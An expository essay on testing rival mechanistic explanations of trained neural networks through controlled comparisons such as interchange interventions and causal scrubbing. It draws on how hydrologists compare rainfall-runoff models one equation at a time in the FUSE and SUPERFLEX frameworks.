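# Testing rival mechanistic explanations of trained networks by controlled structural comparison

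## What it means for two explanations of a network to compete

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by a training procedure, not written by hand. Engineers choose the procedure and the network's layout, but the finished network may translate or do arithmetic well without its makers being able to tell what steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability looks for those steps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

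Researchers regularly propose different algorithms to explain the same network, and when both algorithms reproduce the network's outputs, ordinary testing cannot distinguish them. One way to decide between them is a *controlled structural comparison*, in which the researcher compares two structures that differ in one component and keeps everything else fixed or matched. Hydrologists do much the same when they swap a single equation in a model of a river basin. Such a comparison only makes sense if the two explanations conflict, and many pairs that look like rivals are compatible.

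### The parts of a trained network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any deep learning system. The architecture is a function f(x; θ) that engineers build by chaining simple operations, where x is the input and θ is the set of adjustable numbers, or weights. The data are example inputs with the desired outputs. The task is a formula, the loss L(θ), that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule changes the weights in small steps, typically by θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), which moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, with η setting the step size. Training starts from random weights, called the run's *seed*. A trained network is the architecture with the values of θ after the last update.

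To turn an input into an output, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can record every activation and every weight, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity rather than to anything hidden. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with brains and economies, because researchers can also change any part of a network with perfect precision. They can therefore test claims about its structure very strictly.

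Many of the networks under dispute are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running record, the residual stream, as a shared channel to which each layer adds its output:

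new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one away and see what changes.

At each position, an *attention head* computes how much weight to give the other positions and brings over a weighted mix of the information they hold. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and each of its units, or *neurons*, computes one number from a weighted sum of its inputs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for *directions in activation space*, which are fixed patterns across many activations. The strength of a pattern φ in an activation vector h is the dot product φᵀh. In some language models, adding or subtracting one such direction pushes the model towards or away from refusing a request. All of these are *components*, meaning parts that someone can remove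 or replace.

### The what and the where

A mechanistic explanation of a network consists of two claims, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the what and the where in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The what is an algorithm, and the where specifies which parts of the network carry out which of its steps. In their example of a vision system that recognises rectangles, some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component applies a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles. An explanation needs both claims, because the steps alone describe a way to recognise rectangles that this system might not use, and locating the active parts doesn't explain what they do.

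Researchers usually specify where a network produces a behaviour by identifying a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say produces it. The standard example is the continuation of repeated text. In the sequence ABCAB, where each letter is a token, the natural next token is C, because C followed B earlier. Barez and colleagues describe how two heads produce this continuation in a small transformer with two layers of attention. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. An *induction head* in the second layer uses that information to find C when the current token is B, and makes C more likely as the next token.

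Induction heads drew attention because of *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a prompt that pairs "tree" with "noun", "run" with "verb" and "quick" with "adverb", then gives "fluffy", for which the model should supply "adjective". Induction heads appear abruptly during training, around when in-context learning sharply improves.

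Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what produces a behaviour, because timing alone cannot show that one change caused another. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or another uninformative value. When researchers ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, in-context learning got worse.

An *interchange intervention* replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to run it. Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm requires an *alignment map*, which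 specifies which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. In this network, neurons 1 to 4 of the first hidden layer stand for the result on the first pair, and neurons 5 to 8 for the result on the second.

On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. A swap then replaces the activations of neurons 1 to 4 with those from a run on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match. If those neurons hold the result for the first pair, the network now has two mismatches and should answer True. It does, although each input on its own gives False. The *interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the output matches the prediction.

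A network can score below 100% on this measure even when its ordinary accuracy is perfect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every input right but fails some of the swaps. The proposed algorithm is therefore wrong for that network under the alignment map used, though it might be right under a different map.

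### When two explanations are rivals

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For example, XOR takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it by joining "at least one" and "not both" with AND, or by joining "first but not second" and "second but not first" with OR. The two methods always produce the same output but use different intermediate values, so the claim that the network uses the first method contradicts the claim that it uses the second.

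It is hard to tell whether two explanations compete, mostly because they can differ in their level of detail. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places mechanistic interpretability at the neuroscientist David Marr's algorithmic level, which lies between the input-output function and the low-level machinery. But there is more than one level in between. Geiger and colleagues use the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A true description of the same process can include every comparison and swap, only the state of the list after each pass, or only the fact that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out.

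Geiger and colleagues prove that any coarsening of this sort can be broken down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. This suggests checking, before running any experiment, whether these operations turn one explanation into the other. If they do, and the coarser explanation still predicts the effects of interventions correctly, the two explanations don't compete.

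Research on modular addition shows how hard it can be to tell whether two explanations compete. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by p, as on a clock face with p hours. In the "clock" account, the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles, which yields cos(2π(a+b)/p) and the matching sine. In the "pizza" account, it averages the two points instead, which yields ½[cos(2πa/p) + cos(2πb/p)] and the matching sines. Researchers took these for different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of the same algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together when the numbers are arranged on a suitable circle, and the network picks the answer that many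 of these sets share. They compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that is the same algorithm whether it is programmed with a queue or a linked list.

This may leave us needing only one explanation of how both networks arrive at the right answer, but the two accounts of what leaves the attention layer are still incompatible. McCracken and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that clock and pizza circuits can exist side by side in a single network. Two such accounts conflict only if both are meant to cover the whole behaviour or the same part of it. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, which leaves room for a second mechanism. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only structure in the model that represents refusal.

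Under the formal criterion Sun and Toneva propose, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformer variants of each algorithm and compared the variants' internal representations. A score near 1 means that the comparison could not separate two algorithms. The average score among the sorting algorithms was 0.43, and the score between sorting and counting was 0.01. Rivalry thus seems to come in degrees. Two ways of sorting may be rivals for a researcher who cares about the order of the steps, but nearly equivalent for one who only wants to rule out counting. Sun and Toneva also find that equivalence can't be sensibly defined without fixing a level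 of abstraction, so researchers with rival explanations need to agree on a level first.

However, explanations at different levels can still compete. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the choice of level as a hypothesis. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which scientists could still read task information from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own. Such evidence counts against the claim that the selective neurons alone carry this information, and that claim can't be defended by saying that the population account merely describes the same thing more coarsely.

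### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

To find out which of two conflicting explanations better describes a trained network's mechanism, a researcher can test both on that network without changing its weights. The researcher uses each explanation to predict the results of the same set of interchange interventions, then counts how many of its predictions are correct.

Removing parts from a trained network differs from testing rival explanations, and it may involve one hypothesis or none. It is meant to show whether the trained network depends on a given part for a given behaviour. Training set the remaining weights while that part was present, so no training run produced the damaged network.

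The researcher can also train two networks that differ in one part, so each learns all its weights from scratch. For example, the transformers in the modular addition dispute share the same layers, but one has constant, uniform attention across positions, while the other can learn where to attend. This comparison tests how the part changes what training produces.

Training a network without a certain attention head and ablating that head in a trained network test different things. If the network trained without the head does as well as the original, the task does not require that head. The original may still rely on it, since the second network could have learned another way to do the task. If ablating the head ruins the original's behaviour, the original did rely on it, but a network trained without the head might still have learned the task. Neither result favours one explanation over another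 unless the two explanations predicted different results.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Real rivals may tie even under a suitable comparison. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms on it. They found places in the network where each algorithm reached perfect interchange accuracy. Tens of thousands of explanations of this one network passed one of their tests. A high score for a favoured explanation is therefore weak evidence against a rival that nobody has scored.

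A part may also matter without doing what the hypothesis says it does. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role. In their example, briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so its immediate effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In language models, an ablation can instead understate an attention head's contribution, because later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

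To show what a part does, and not only that it matters, Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation they attribute to it and work out where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. If a head is an induction head, ablating it should make the model's predictions worse, but many other hypotheses about the head imply the same result. The induction hypothesis more specifically implies that predictions should get worse mainly for tokens that continue a repeated sequence, and that pasting in the head's output from a text where D followed B should make the model more likely to continue with D.

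## How hydrologists compare models one component at a time

Hydrologists also have rival explanations that fit the same data equally well, and some have built software to compare the rivals one equation at a time. A catchment, or river basin, is all the land that drains to one point on a river. A *rainfall-runoff model* computes a river's flow from the rain that falls on its catchment. It tracks the water in the soil, with an equation for each process that moves water. Surface runoff is rain that reaches the river without entering the soil, percolation is drainage from the upper soil to the lower soil, and base flow is slow seepage from the lower soil into the river. The equations contain parameters, adjustable numbers that hydrologists can rarely measure at the scale of a whole catchment, so they usually fit them to past records of the river, which is called calibration.

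### Why comparing whole models explained little

Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011), in *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling*, complain that there are too many hydrological models. In several experiments, models that represented natural processes quite differently predicted streamflow about equally well. A good fit to streamflow was therefore weak evidence about how the water had reached the river.

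These experiments, called model intercomparisons, gave the same input data to models from different research groups. The Model Parameter Estimation Experiment (MOPEX), for example, compared eight models using data from twelve basins in the eastern United States. Intercomparisons showed how widely simulations could differ, but rarely why. Clark, Slater and colleagues (2008), in *Framework for Understanding Structural Errors (FUSE)*, attribute the difficulty of explaining these differences to the number of ways in which any two models differ. Each model had its own equations for runoff, percolation and base flow, and these equations affect one another. For instance, a model that drains its upper soil too fast may also have too little saturated ground, and so produce too little surface runoff. The MOPEX groups had also calibrated their models in different ways, so a higher score could come from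 better equations or from better calibration.

Hydrologists who worked on a single model seldom learned more, because they usually tried only one equation for each process. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia include some of their own earlier work in this criticism. Other researchers compared versions of a model, but mostly by adding parts to a simple one until it performed well. This can show that more detail helps, but not whether a different equation of the same complexity would have worked as well.

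### How FUSE isolates each decision

FUSE is a program that builds rainfall-runoff models from interchangeable equations. Every FUSE model treats the basin as a single unit, advances one day at a time, and divides the soil into an upper layer above the water table and a lower layer below it. Clark and colleagues listed the decisions that anyone building such a model has to make, and took several options for each from four established "parent" models: the US Geological Survey's PRMS, the US National Weather Service's Sacramento model, TOPMODEL and ARNO/VIC.

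Some of the options depend on the distinction between tension water, which the soil can hold against gravity, and free water, the excess that drains. The following decisions varied:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Upper soil layer | One store for all water; separate stores for tension water and free water; or the same with the tension store split in two |
| Lower soil layer and base flow | Four pairings of a type of store with a base flow equation |
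| Percolation | Depends on all the water in the upper layer; on its free water only; or on its free water and on how dry the lower layer is |
| Surface runoff | The saturated share of the basin depends on the upper layer's tension water; on all its water; or on the water in the lower layer |

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 models. The lower layer and base flow count as one decision because other pairings would have added nothing new. Clark and colleagues removed combinations with incompatible parts, which left 79 models.

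Everything else was the same for all 79 models. They received the same daily series of rain and snowmelt and the same series of potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited). A separate snow model computed the snowmelt beforehand, so differences in results could not come from how the models treated snow. The models also shared one evaporation scheme, one rule for the delay before water reaches the basin outlet, one numerical solver and one calibration procedure. Clark and colleagues wanted models that were equally complete and plausible, so that none could perform better merely because it included a process the others lacked.

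FUSE swaps individual equations, whereas earlier modular systems linked whole submodels. Replacing an entire soil module changes the layers, percolation and runoff all at once, which repeats the problem of the intercomparisons on a smaller scale.

### One swap in numbers

Two of the percolation equations show what such a swap does. Let S be the water in the upper layer and Smax the most it can hold, and let F and Fmax be the same quantities for free water only. The daily percolation q is then either

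q = ku(S/Smax)^c

or

q = ku(F/Fmax)^c

Here ku is the rate when the layer is full, and c controls how sharply drainage falls as the soil dries. The first equation comes from VIC and the second from PRMS.

Suppose the layer can hold 200 mm of water, of which the first 100 mm is tension water, and ku is 50 mm a day. On a dry day the layer contains 80 mm, all of it tension water, so F is zero. With c = 2, the first equation gives 50 × 0.4² = 8 mm of percolation a day, and the second gives none. If the two models are otherwise identical, any later difference between them in the lower soil or the river must come from this equation.

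However, hydrologists recalibrate a model after changing it, and in FUSE the calibration can choose any c between 1 and 20. At c = 20 the first equation gives about half a millionth of a millimetre on the same dry day, which is as good as zero. The two equations can in fact come close to each other over the whole range of wetness:

| Water in the layer (mm) | All water, c = 2 | Free water, c = 2 | All water, c = 20 | Free water, c = 10 |
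|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 28.1 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 190 | 45.1 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| 200 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With c = 2 in both, the two equations differ by more than 15 mm a day when the layer holds 150 mm. With c = 20 in one and c = 10 in the other, they never differ by more than about 0.7 mm a day, and no record of a real river would be precise enough to separate them. Here, refitting the parameters hides the effect of changing the equation, which is called *compensation*. It need not happen in every basin. Clark and colleagues note that modellers often give the first equation a large exponent, to limit drainage from dry soil, but that the exponent of the second is often close to 1. With c = 1, the second equation would give 25 mm a day of drainage at 150 mm, and the two would again be easy to tell apart.

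The line between a model's structure and its parameters is not sharp, because two equations can be different hypotheses for some parameter values and practically the same hypothesis for others. A researcher who compares two equations should therefore also report the fitted values. A fitted exponent at the edge of its allowed range may be a sign that one equation is approximating the other.

### What the 79 models showed

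Clark and colleagues ran all 79 models on two of the MOPEX basins, the French Broad River in North Carolina, which was the wettest of the twelve, and the Guadalupe River in Texas, which was the driest. For each model, a search of up to 10,000 trials looked for the parameters that minimised the error in daily flow from 1980 to 1990. They then scored the models with the Nash-Sutcliffe measure:

NS = 1 − Σ(simulated − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

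A perfect simulation scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0.

On the French Broad River, most of the 79 models scored close to 0.8. Clark and colleagues conclude that parameters can compensate for differences in structure there, so even a well-controlled comparison could not show which equations were better. The eight original MOPEX models had differed a good deal on the same river. Their equations differed too, but the narrow spread of the 79 models' scores suggests that much of the disagreement may have come from differences in how the groups calibrated them.

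On the Guadalupe the scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.65, and Clark and colleagues looked for the source of the spread. About 70 percent of the total error came from only ten days in the eleven years. The largest errors fell on days of heavy rain, which pointed to surface runoff. The best models all used the same equation, the TOPMODEL option, in which the water in the lower soil layer determines how much of the basin is saturated.

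This is a more specific result than an intercomparison could give, but it is still weak evidence that the Guadalupe basin works that way. Nobody had measurements of the basin's saturated area to compare with the simulations. None of the 79 models included runoff from rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the equations for saturated area may have made up for this omission. Most of the models also erred in the same direction on the same storms, which could be due to a shared weakness or to errors in the rainfall data. Comparing the models with one another can't reveal either problem, because both would affect all the models in the same way.

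### From single swaps to a strategy

The 2011 paper turns this practice into a general method. The method's name comes from the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who in 1890 advised scientists to work with several hypotheses at once, because a scientist with only one develops a "parental affection" for it. Clark and colleagues add that a hydrological model is itself a set of hypotheses. It includes a claim about each process and claims about how the processes connect, and a single score for the whole model doesn't test any of these separately.

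Their strategy has three stages:

1. Try several options for one component, keep the rest of the model fixed, and compare each option with observations.
2. Repeat the same swap inside models with a different architecture.
3. Change several components together to find out how the decisions interact.

The second stage is needed because an equation can behave differently in different architectures, so an option that outperforms the alternatives in one may do worse than them in another. For example, TOPMODEL and VIC have similar equations for surface runoff, and in both the saturated area grows with the amount of stored water. But TOPMODEL uses the water stored below the water table and VIC uses the water stored above it, so the saturated areas expand and shrink at different times.

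A made-up example shows what the third stage can reveal. Suppose a model scores 0.60. A new percolation equation alone raises the score to 0.61, and a new runoff equation alone lowers it to 0.59. If the two effects added up, the model with both equations would score 0.60. If it scores 0.70, the two equations work much better together than apart, and someone who had tested them one at a time would have discarded the new runoff equation. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since the full list of FUSE options allows more than a thousand models. Clark and colleagues point to another study that used only five models, chosen so that the differences between them isolated particular components.

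The strategy also requires researchers to keep a model's equations separate from the method that solves them. The percolation equation gives a rate at each instant, but a computer has to work in steps. For a full upper layer of 200 mm, with ku = 50 mm a day, c = 2 and no other flows, a crude solver computes the rate at the start of the day, applies it all day and removes 50 mm. In the exact solution, only 40 mm drains because the rate falls as the layer dries. This 10 mm error is larger than the 8 mm difference between the two percolation equations on the dry day. If two models use different solvers, a difference in their scores may come entirely from the solvers.

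Finally, the comparison needs measurements that are sensitive to the component under test. Total error in streamflow mixes the effects of all the equations, but the river's decline after rain stops mostly reflects base flow. Some hydrologists test vertical drainage with the slope of the flow-duration curve, which shows how often the river exceeds each level of flow. Others use new kinds of data, such as soil moisture, groundwater levels or isotopes that indicate how long the water has spent in the ground. These diagnostics can also depend on assumptions, such as the hypothesis that a certain slope reflects drainage.

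### Comparing models with the ground

SUPERFLEX, a later framework, builds models from generic parts such as stores and the flows between them. Independent measurements were central to its first applications. Kavetski and Fenicia (2011), in *Elements of a flexible approach for conceptual hydrological modeling*, used it to build seven model structures and ran them, along with one popular fixed model, on one catchment in New Zealand and three in Luxembourg. The fixed model could not accommodate the differences between the catchments, such as how strongly flow varied with the seasons.

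Fieldwork helped explain which model structures worked in which catchments. The New Zealand catchment is small, steep and nearly always wet, with almost impermeable rock below the soil, so its response to rain is simple. The largest of the Luxembourg catchments has a lot of sandstone, which stores water and feeds the river through the summer. In these two catchments, Kavetski and Fenicia also compared the water levels inside their models with well measurements that they had not used for calibration. They call a model realistic only if it represents the processes that matter in a catchment and its parts behave like those processes. The second condition is much harder to meet than a good fit to the river's flow.

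SUPERFLEX can also test broader hypotheses than which equation to use. Fenicia, Kavetski and colleagues (2016), in *From spatially variable streamflow to distributed hydrological models*, asked whether geology or topography has more control over streamflow in the Attert, a catchment of about 300 square kilometres in Luxembourg with ten gauging stations. They divided the land by rock type in some models and by slope and height above the streams in others. The models based on geology predicted flow better in places and periods outside the calibration data and captured more of the variation between stations. This supports geology, but rock type and topography are not independent in the Attert. The marl areas, for instance, slope gently and include extensive plateaus, while the sandstone valleys are V-shaped. The comparison can therefore separate the two hypotheses only where the two ways of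 dividing the land differ.

*Incremental model breakdown to assess the multi-hypotheses problem* (Jehn, Breuer and colleagues, 2018) is probably the closest work in hydrology to ablating a network. The researchers started with a model of the Fulda catchment in Germany that contained every process they thought might matter, then made 13 simpler versions by disabling between one and four parts. If a simpler version could no longer fit the river's flow acceptably, they counted the missing process as necessary. From what remained they built a final model with 10 parameters, down from 19. It performed better than the original model but did not beat HBV Light, an established model.

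This procedure recalibrates the model after each removal, so it is closer to training a second network without the part than to an ablation. It can show that the data do not require a process, but not that the process is absent from the catchment. For example, waterworks take drinking water for 80,000 people from the Fulda catchment, and a model that fitted the river data well without these withdrawals would not show that they don't occur.

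### When to reject a model

Jehn and colleagues decided whether a fit was acceptable using Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), which the hydrologists Keith Beven and Andrew Binley introduced in 1992. A GLUE user runs a model with a very large number of parameter sets, scores each run, and keeps those that meet a threshold as "behavioural". The spread of the behavioural runs indicates how uncertain the predictions are. Jehn and colleagues required a Nash-Sutcliffe score above 0.5, a total flow within 25 percent of the observed total, and a typical error below 0.7 standard deviations of the observed flow. The first and third criteria are nearly the same test, because an error of 0.7 standard deviations corresponds to a Nash-Sutcliffe score of 0.51.

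Hydrologists keep many runs because of *equifinality*. Beven (2012), in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, uses this word for cases where many structures and parameter sets fit the observations acceptably but may make different predictions. He also describes the paradox that adding processes to make a model more realistic adds parameters to fit, which makes the candidates harder to tell apart.

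In their 2011 paper, Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia called GLUE a superficial way to evaluate models. They objected that the user chooses both the score and the threshold, and that the method lumps errors in the data together with errors in the model. Beven, Smith and colleagues (2012), in a comment on that paper, argued that rejecting models is good when properly justified, because it makes scientists ask what went wrong. In *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al* (2012), Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia answered that they also favour rejection, but of individual components rather than whole models, since a model that fails may still contain some good ideas. They added that GLUE does not protect against errors that cancel each other, and cited experiments on idealised test cases in which it underestimated the total uncertainty of the predictions.

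Beven's case rests on the kinds of error found in hydrological data. In *GLUE*, a review of the method's first twenty years, Beven and Binley (2014) stress that its basis is hydrological and not statistical. Standard statistical tests work well when errors are random, but many errors in hydrology come from a lack of knowledge. A sparse network of rain gauges can miss most of a local storm. Hydrologists usually estimate a river's flow from its height, using a curve that they often have to extrapolate for floods. A formal test that treats such errors as random will overstate the evidence for one model over another.

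Beven, in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, points out that a statistical likelihood can become extremely small but never zero. Likelihoods can therefore rank models but cannot reject them all, even when all are poor. He acknowledges that critics widely attacked the early thresholds as subjective. His remedy is to set *limits of acceptability* before running any model, based on what is known about errors in the observations. When researchers ran the widely used SWAT model five million times for a small English catchment, they had to make the limits 5.3 times wider to keep even the best 1,001 runs. How much widening to allow is still a judgement, but other people can inspect it. Beven would probably accept a model that needed limits twice as wide, but perhaps not one that needed them ten times as wide.

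These positions conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests, because the methods address different questions, and a researcher can use both. Swapping one component shows which of two options does better, though both may be inadequate. A limit of acceptability shows whether a model is adequate, but a failure does not reveal which part is at fault. Clark and colleagues themselves cite a study that tested alternative model components within an extended version of GLUE. Beven's insistence on setting the limits in advance seems right in either case, since someone who has already seen the scores can always choose a threshold that their preferred model passes.

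### What carries over to trained networks

Applying this strategy to neural networks relies on an analogy and is not an established practice. In hydrology, the target is the basin, and the models are hypotheses about it. In interpretability, the target is the trained network, and the hypotheses are proposed algorithms for it. Swapping the percolation equation therefore corresponds to changing one step of a proposed algorithm and testing both versions on the same network. Changing the network's architecture and retraining it is more like paving over a hillside and watching how the river responds, which can be informative but changes the system being explained.

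In some respects, researchers who study networks are much better off than hydrologists. They can record every activation of a network, whereas a hydrologist observes the inside of a basin only through a few wells and probes. No one can set the soil of an entire catchment to 80 mm of water and measure how much drains, but an interchange intervention does something similar to a network in seconds. Researchers can also retrain a network from many seeds, while the Guadalupe has only one history. Recorded activations contain almost no measurement error, which removes the main reason for widening Beven's limits. So if a network does not behave as an explanation predicts, the fault lies with the explanation, the alignment map or the intervention.

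Compensation is also a problem when testing explanations of trained networks. Searching for an alignment map resembles calibration, because the researcher adjusts the map until the proposed algorithm fits. A flexible enough map may make even a wrong algorithm fit, much as a large exponent makes one percolation equation imitate the other. Two different algorithms both reached perfect interchange accuracy on the small XOR network, just as nearly every model structure did well on the French Broad River.

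The greatest difference from hydrology is that networks have no agreed list of processes. Hydrologists disagree about the equation for percolation, but they agree that water percolates, evaporates and runs off. They could take their options from four existing models, and the water balance constrains every combination, because water that leaves one store has to go somewhere. A network's architecture provides a list of heads and neurons, but these need not correspond to the steps of an algorithm. One step may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in several unrelated steps. Removing a single head therefore changes one component of the architecture but may change several components of the mechanism. To swap one step at a time, researchers first have to propose what the steps are, and they need to test that proposal as much as the options for each step.

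## Writing each hypothesis so that it can fail

Suppose someone claims that a network computes XOR by checking for "at least one, but not both". No experiment could contradict this claim as stated, because any network that gets XOR right behaves as if it did this. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to write down a small graph of variables, a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones, and an alignment map that assigns neurons to each variable. Together these imply which changes to the network should alter its output and which should not.

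The inputs are two bits, A and B, and 01 means A = 0 and B = 1. The graph has two intermediate variables, P = A OR B and Q = A AND B, and the output is P AND NOT Q. Suppose the alignment map assigns one group of neurons, G1, to P and another, G2, to Q. The claim then implies that pasting G1's activations from a run on 01, 10 or 11 into a run on 00 should change the answer from 0 to 1. Pasting them from 01 into a run on 10 should not change the answer, because P is 1 on both inputs. Pasting them from any input into a run on 11 should leave the answer at 0, because Q is 1 there.

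### Two rivals that differ in one row

The rival method from the first section is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). Call this the two-case account, because it checks the two cases in which exactly one bit is 1, and call the first one the subtraction account, because it takes "both" away from "at least one". Listing every decision behind each account, as the designers of FUSE did for river models, shows whether a comparison between them is controlled:

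| Decision | Subtraction account | Two-case account |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to explain | XOR on all four inputs | Same |
| Level of detail | Two intermediate variables, each 0 or 1 | Same |
| Location of the variables | G1 for one, G2 for the other | Same |
| Part played by other neurons | None | Same |
| What G1 and G2 hold, and how the network joins them | "At least one" and "both", joined by AND NOT | "First but not second" and "second but not first", joined by OR |

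The last row counts as one decision because neither pair of variables works with the other pair's joining rule. For example, P OR Q is just A OR B. If the accounts also placed their variables in different neurons, we could not tell from a failed test whether the algorithm or the location was wrong.

Only interventions can separate the two accounts. There are 16 ways to paste G1's activations from one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), counting the four where the two are the same. The accounts disagree on six of them:

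| Base | Source | Normal answer on the base | Subtraction predicts | Two-case predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the subtraction account predicts a change from the normal answer in the top three rows, and only the two-case account predicts one in the bottom three. A good test uses swaps from both halves. If a researcher tried only the top three rows and the answer never changed, the two-case account might be right, or G1 might have no effect on the output.

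Interchange accuracy summarises all the swaps for one variable. In the form that Méloux and colleagues use, it is

interchange accuracy = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[H(b, s) = M(b, s)]

N is the number of possible inputs, b is the base input and s is the source input. H(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable under test has the value it would have on s, and M(b, s) is the network's output on b after the matching swap of activations. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Large models have too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers estimate the score from a sample. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) scores proposed accounts of language models in this way.

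The raw score can mislead. If the network really runs the subtraction account, the two-case account still matches it on 10 of the 16 swaps, or 62.5 percent. A group of neurons with no effect on the output would score higher, matching either account on 11 of 16, because both accounts predict that most swaps leave the answer unchanged. And when base and source are the same input, the swap tests only ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small Boolean network that fails six of 32 swaps, for an interchange accuracy of 81.25 percent. To interpret that score, we need to know how many of the 32 swaps could have failed if a plausible rival were true.

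It is better to compare two accounts by scoring them on the swaps where they disagree. On the six such swaps in the table, one account scores 100 percent and the other zero. This also works for larger tasks, because running two proposed algorithms takes almost no compute. A researcher can compute both predictions for many pairs of inputs and run the network only on the pairs where the predictions differ.

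### Testing a whole graph by causal scrubbing

Interchange accuracy tests one variable at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes how to test a whole graph at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. The score compares the network's performance after these replacements with its normal performance.

For the subtraction account, one round goes like this:

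1. Draw a reference input at random, say 01. The right answer is 1, "at least one" is 1 and "both" is 0.
2. For G1, draw an input on which "at least one" is also 1. The choices are 01, 10 and 11. Say the draw gives 11.
3. For G2, draw an input on which "both" is also 0, say 00.
4. For every neuron that the account treats as irrelevant, use the activation from a random input.
5. Compute the network's output from all these activations and compare it with the right answer for 01.

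In a deeper graph, the procedure repeats steps 2 to 4 for the variables that feed each of these, until it reaches the inputs. It then averages the results over many rounds.

A network that runs the subtraction account gives the correct answer, 1, here and is also correct in every other round. If the network instead runs the two-case account, G1 holds "first but not second", which is 0 on input 11, and G2 holds "second but not first", which is 0 on input 00, so the network wrongly answers 0. Averaged over all possible draws, it would be right 61 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance, so scrubbing would reject the subtraction account.

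Redwood Research used the method to test the simplest account of induction in a small attention-only model with two layers. This account recovered only 35 percent of the model's performance on text where induction tends to help. An amended version, in which the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and some information takes extra routes, recovered 86 percent. This suggests that the simple account is incomplete rather than wrong.

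In a second model, which checks whether parentheses balance, less detailed hypotheses recovered 84 to 88 percent of performance, while a more detailed one that combined them recovered 72 percent. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways. The score therefore favours vague hypotheses over detailed ones, and researchers should compare rivals only when they are equally detailed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later suggested that few researchers had built on the method partly because it made their explanations look bad.

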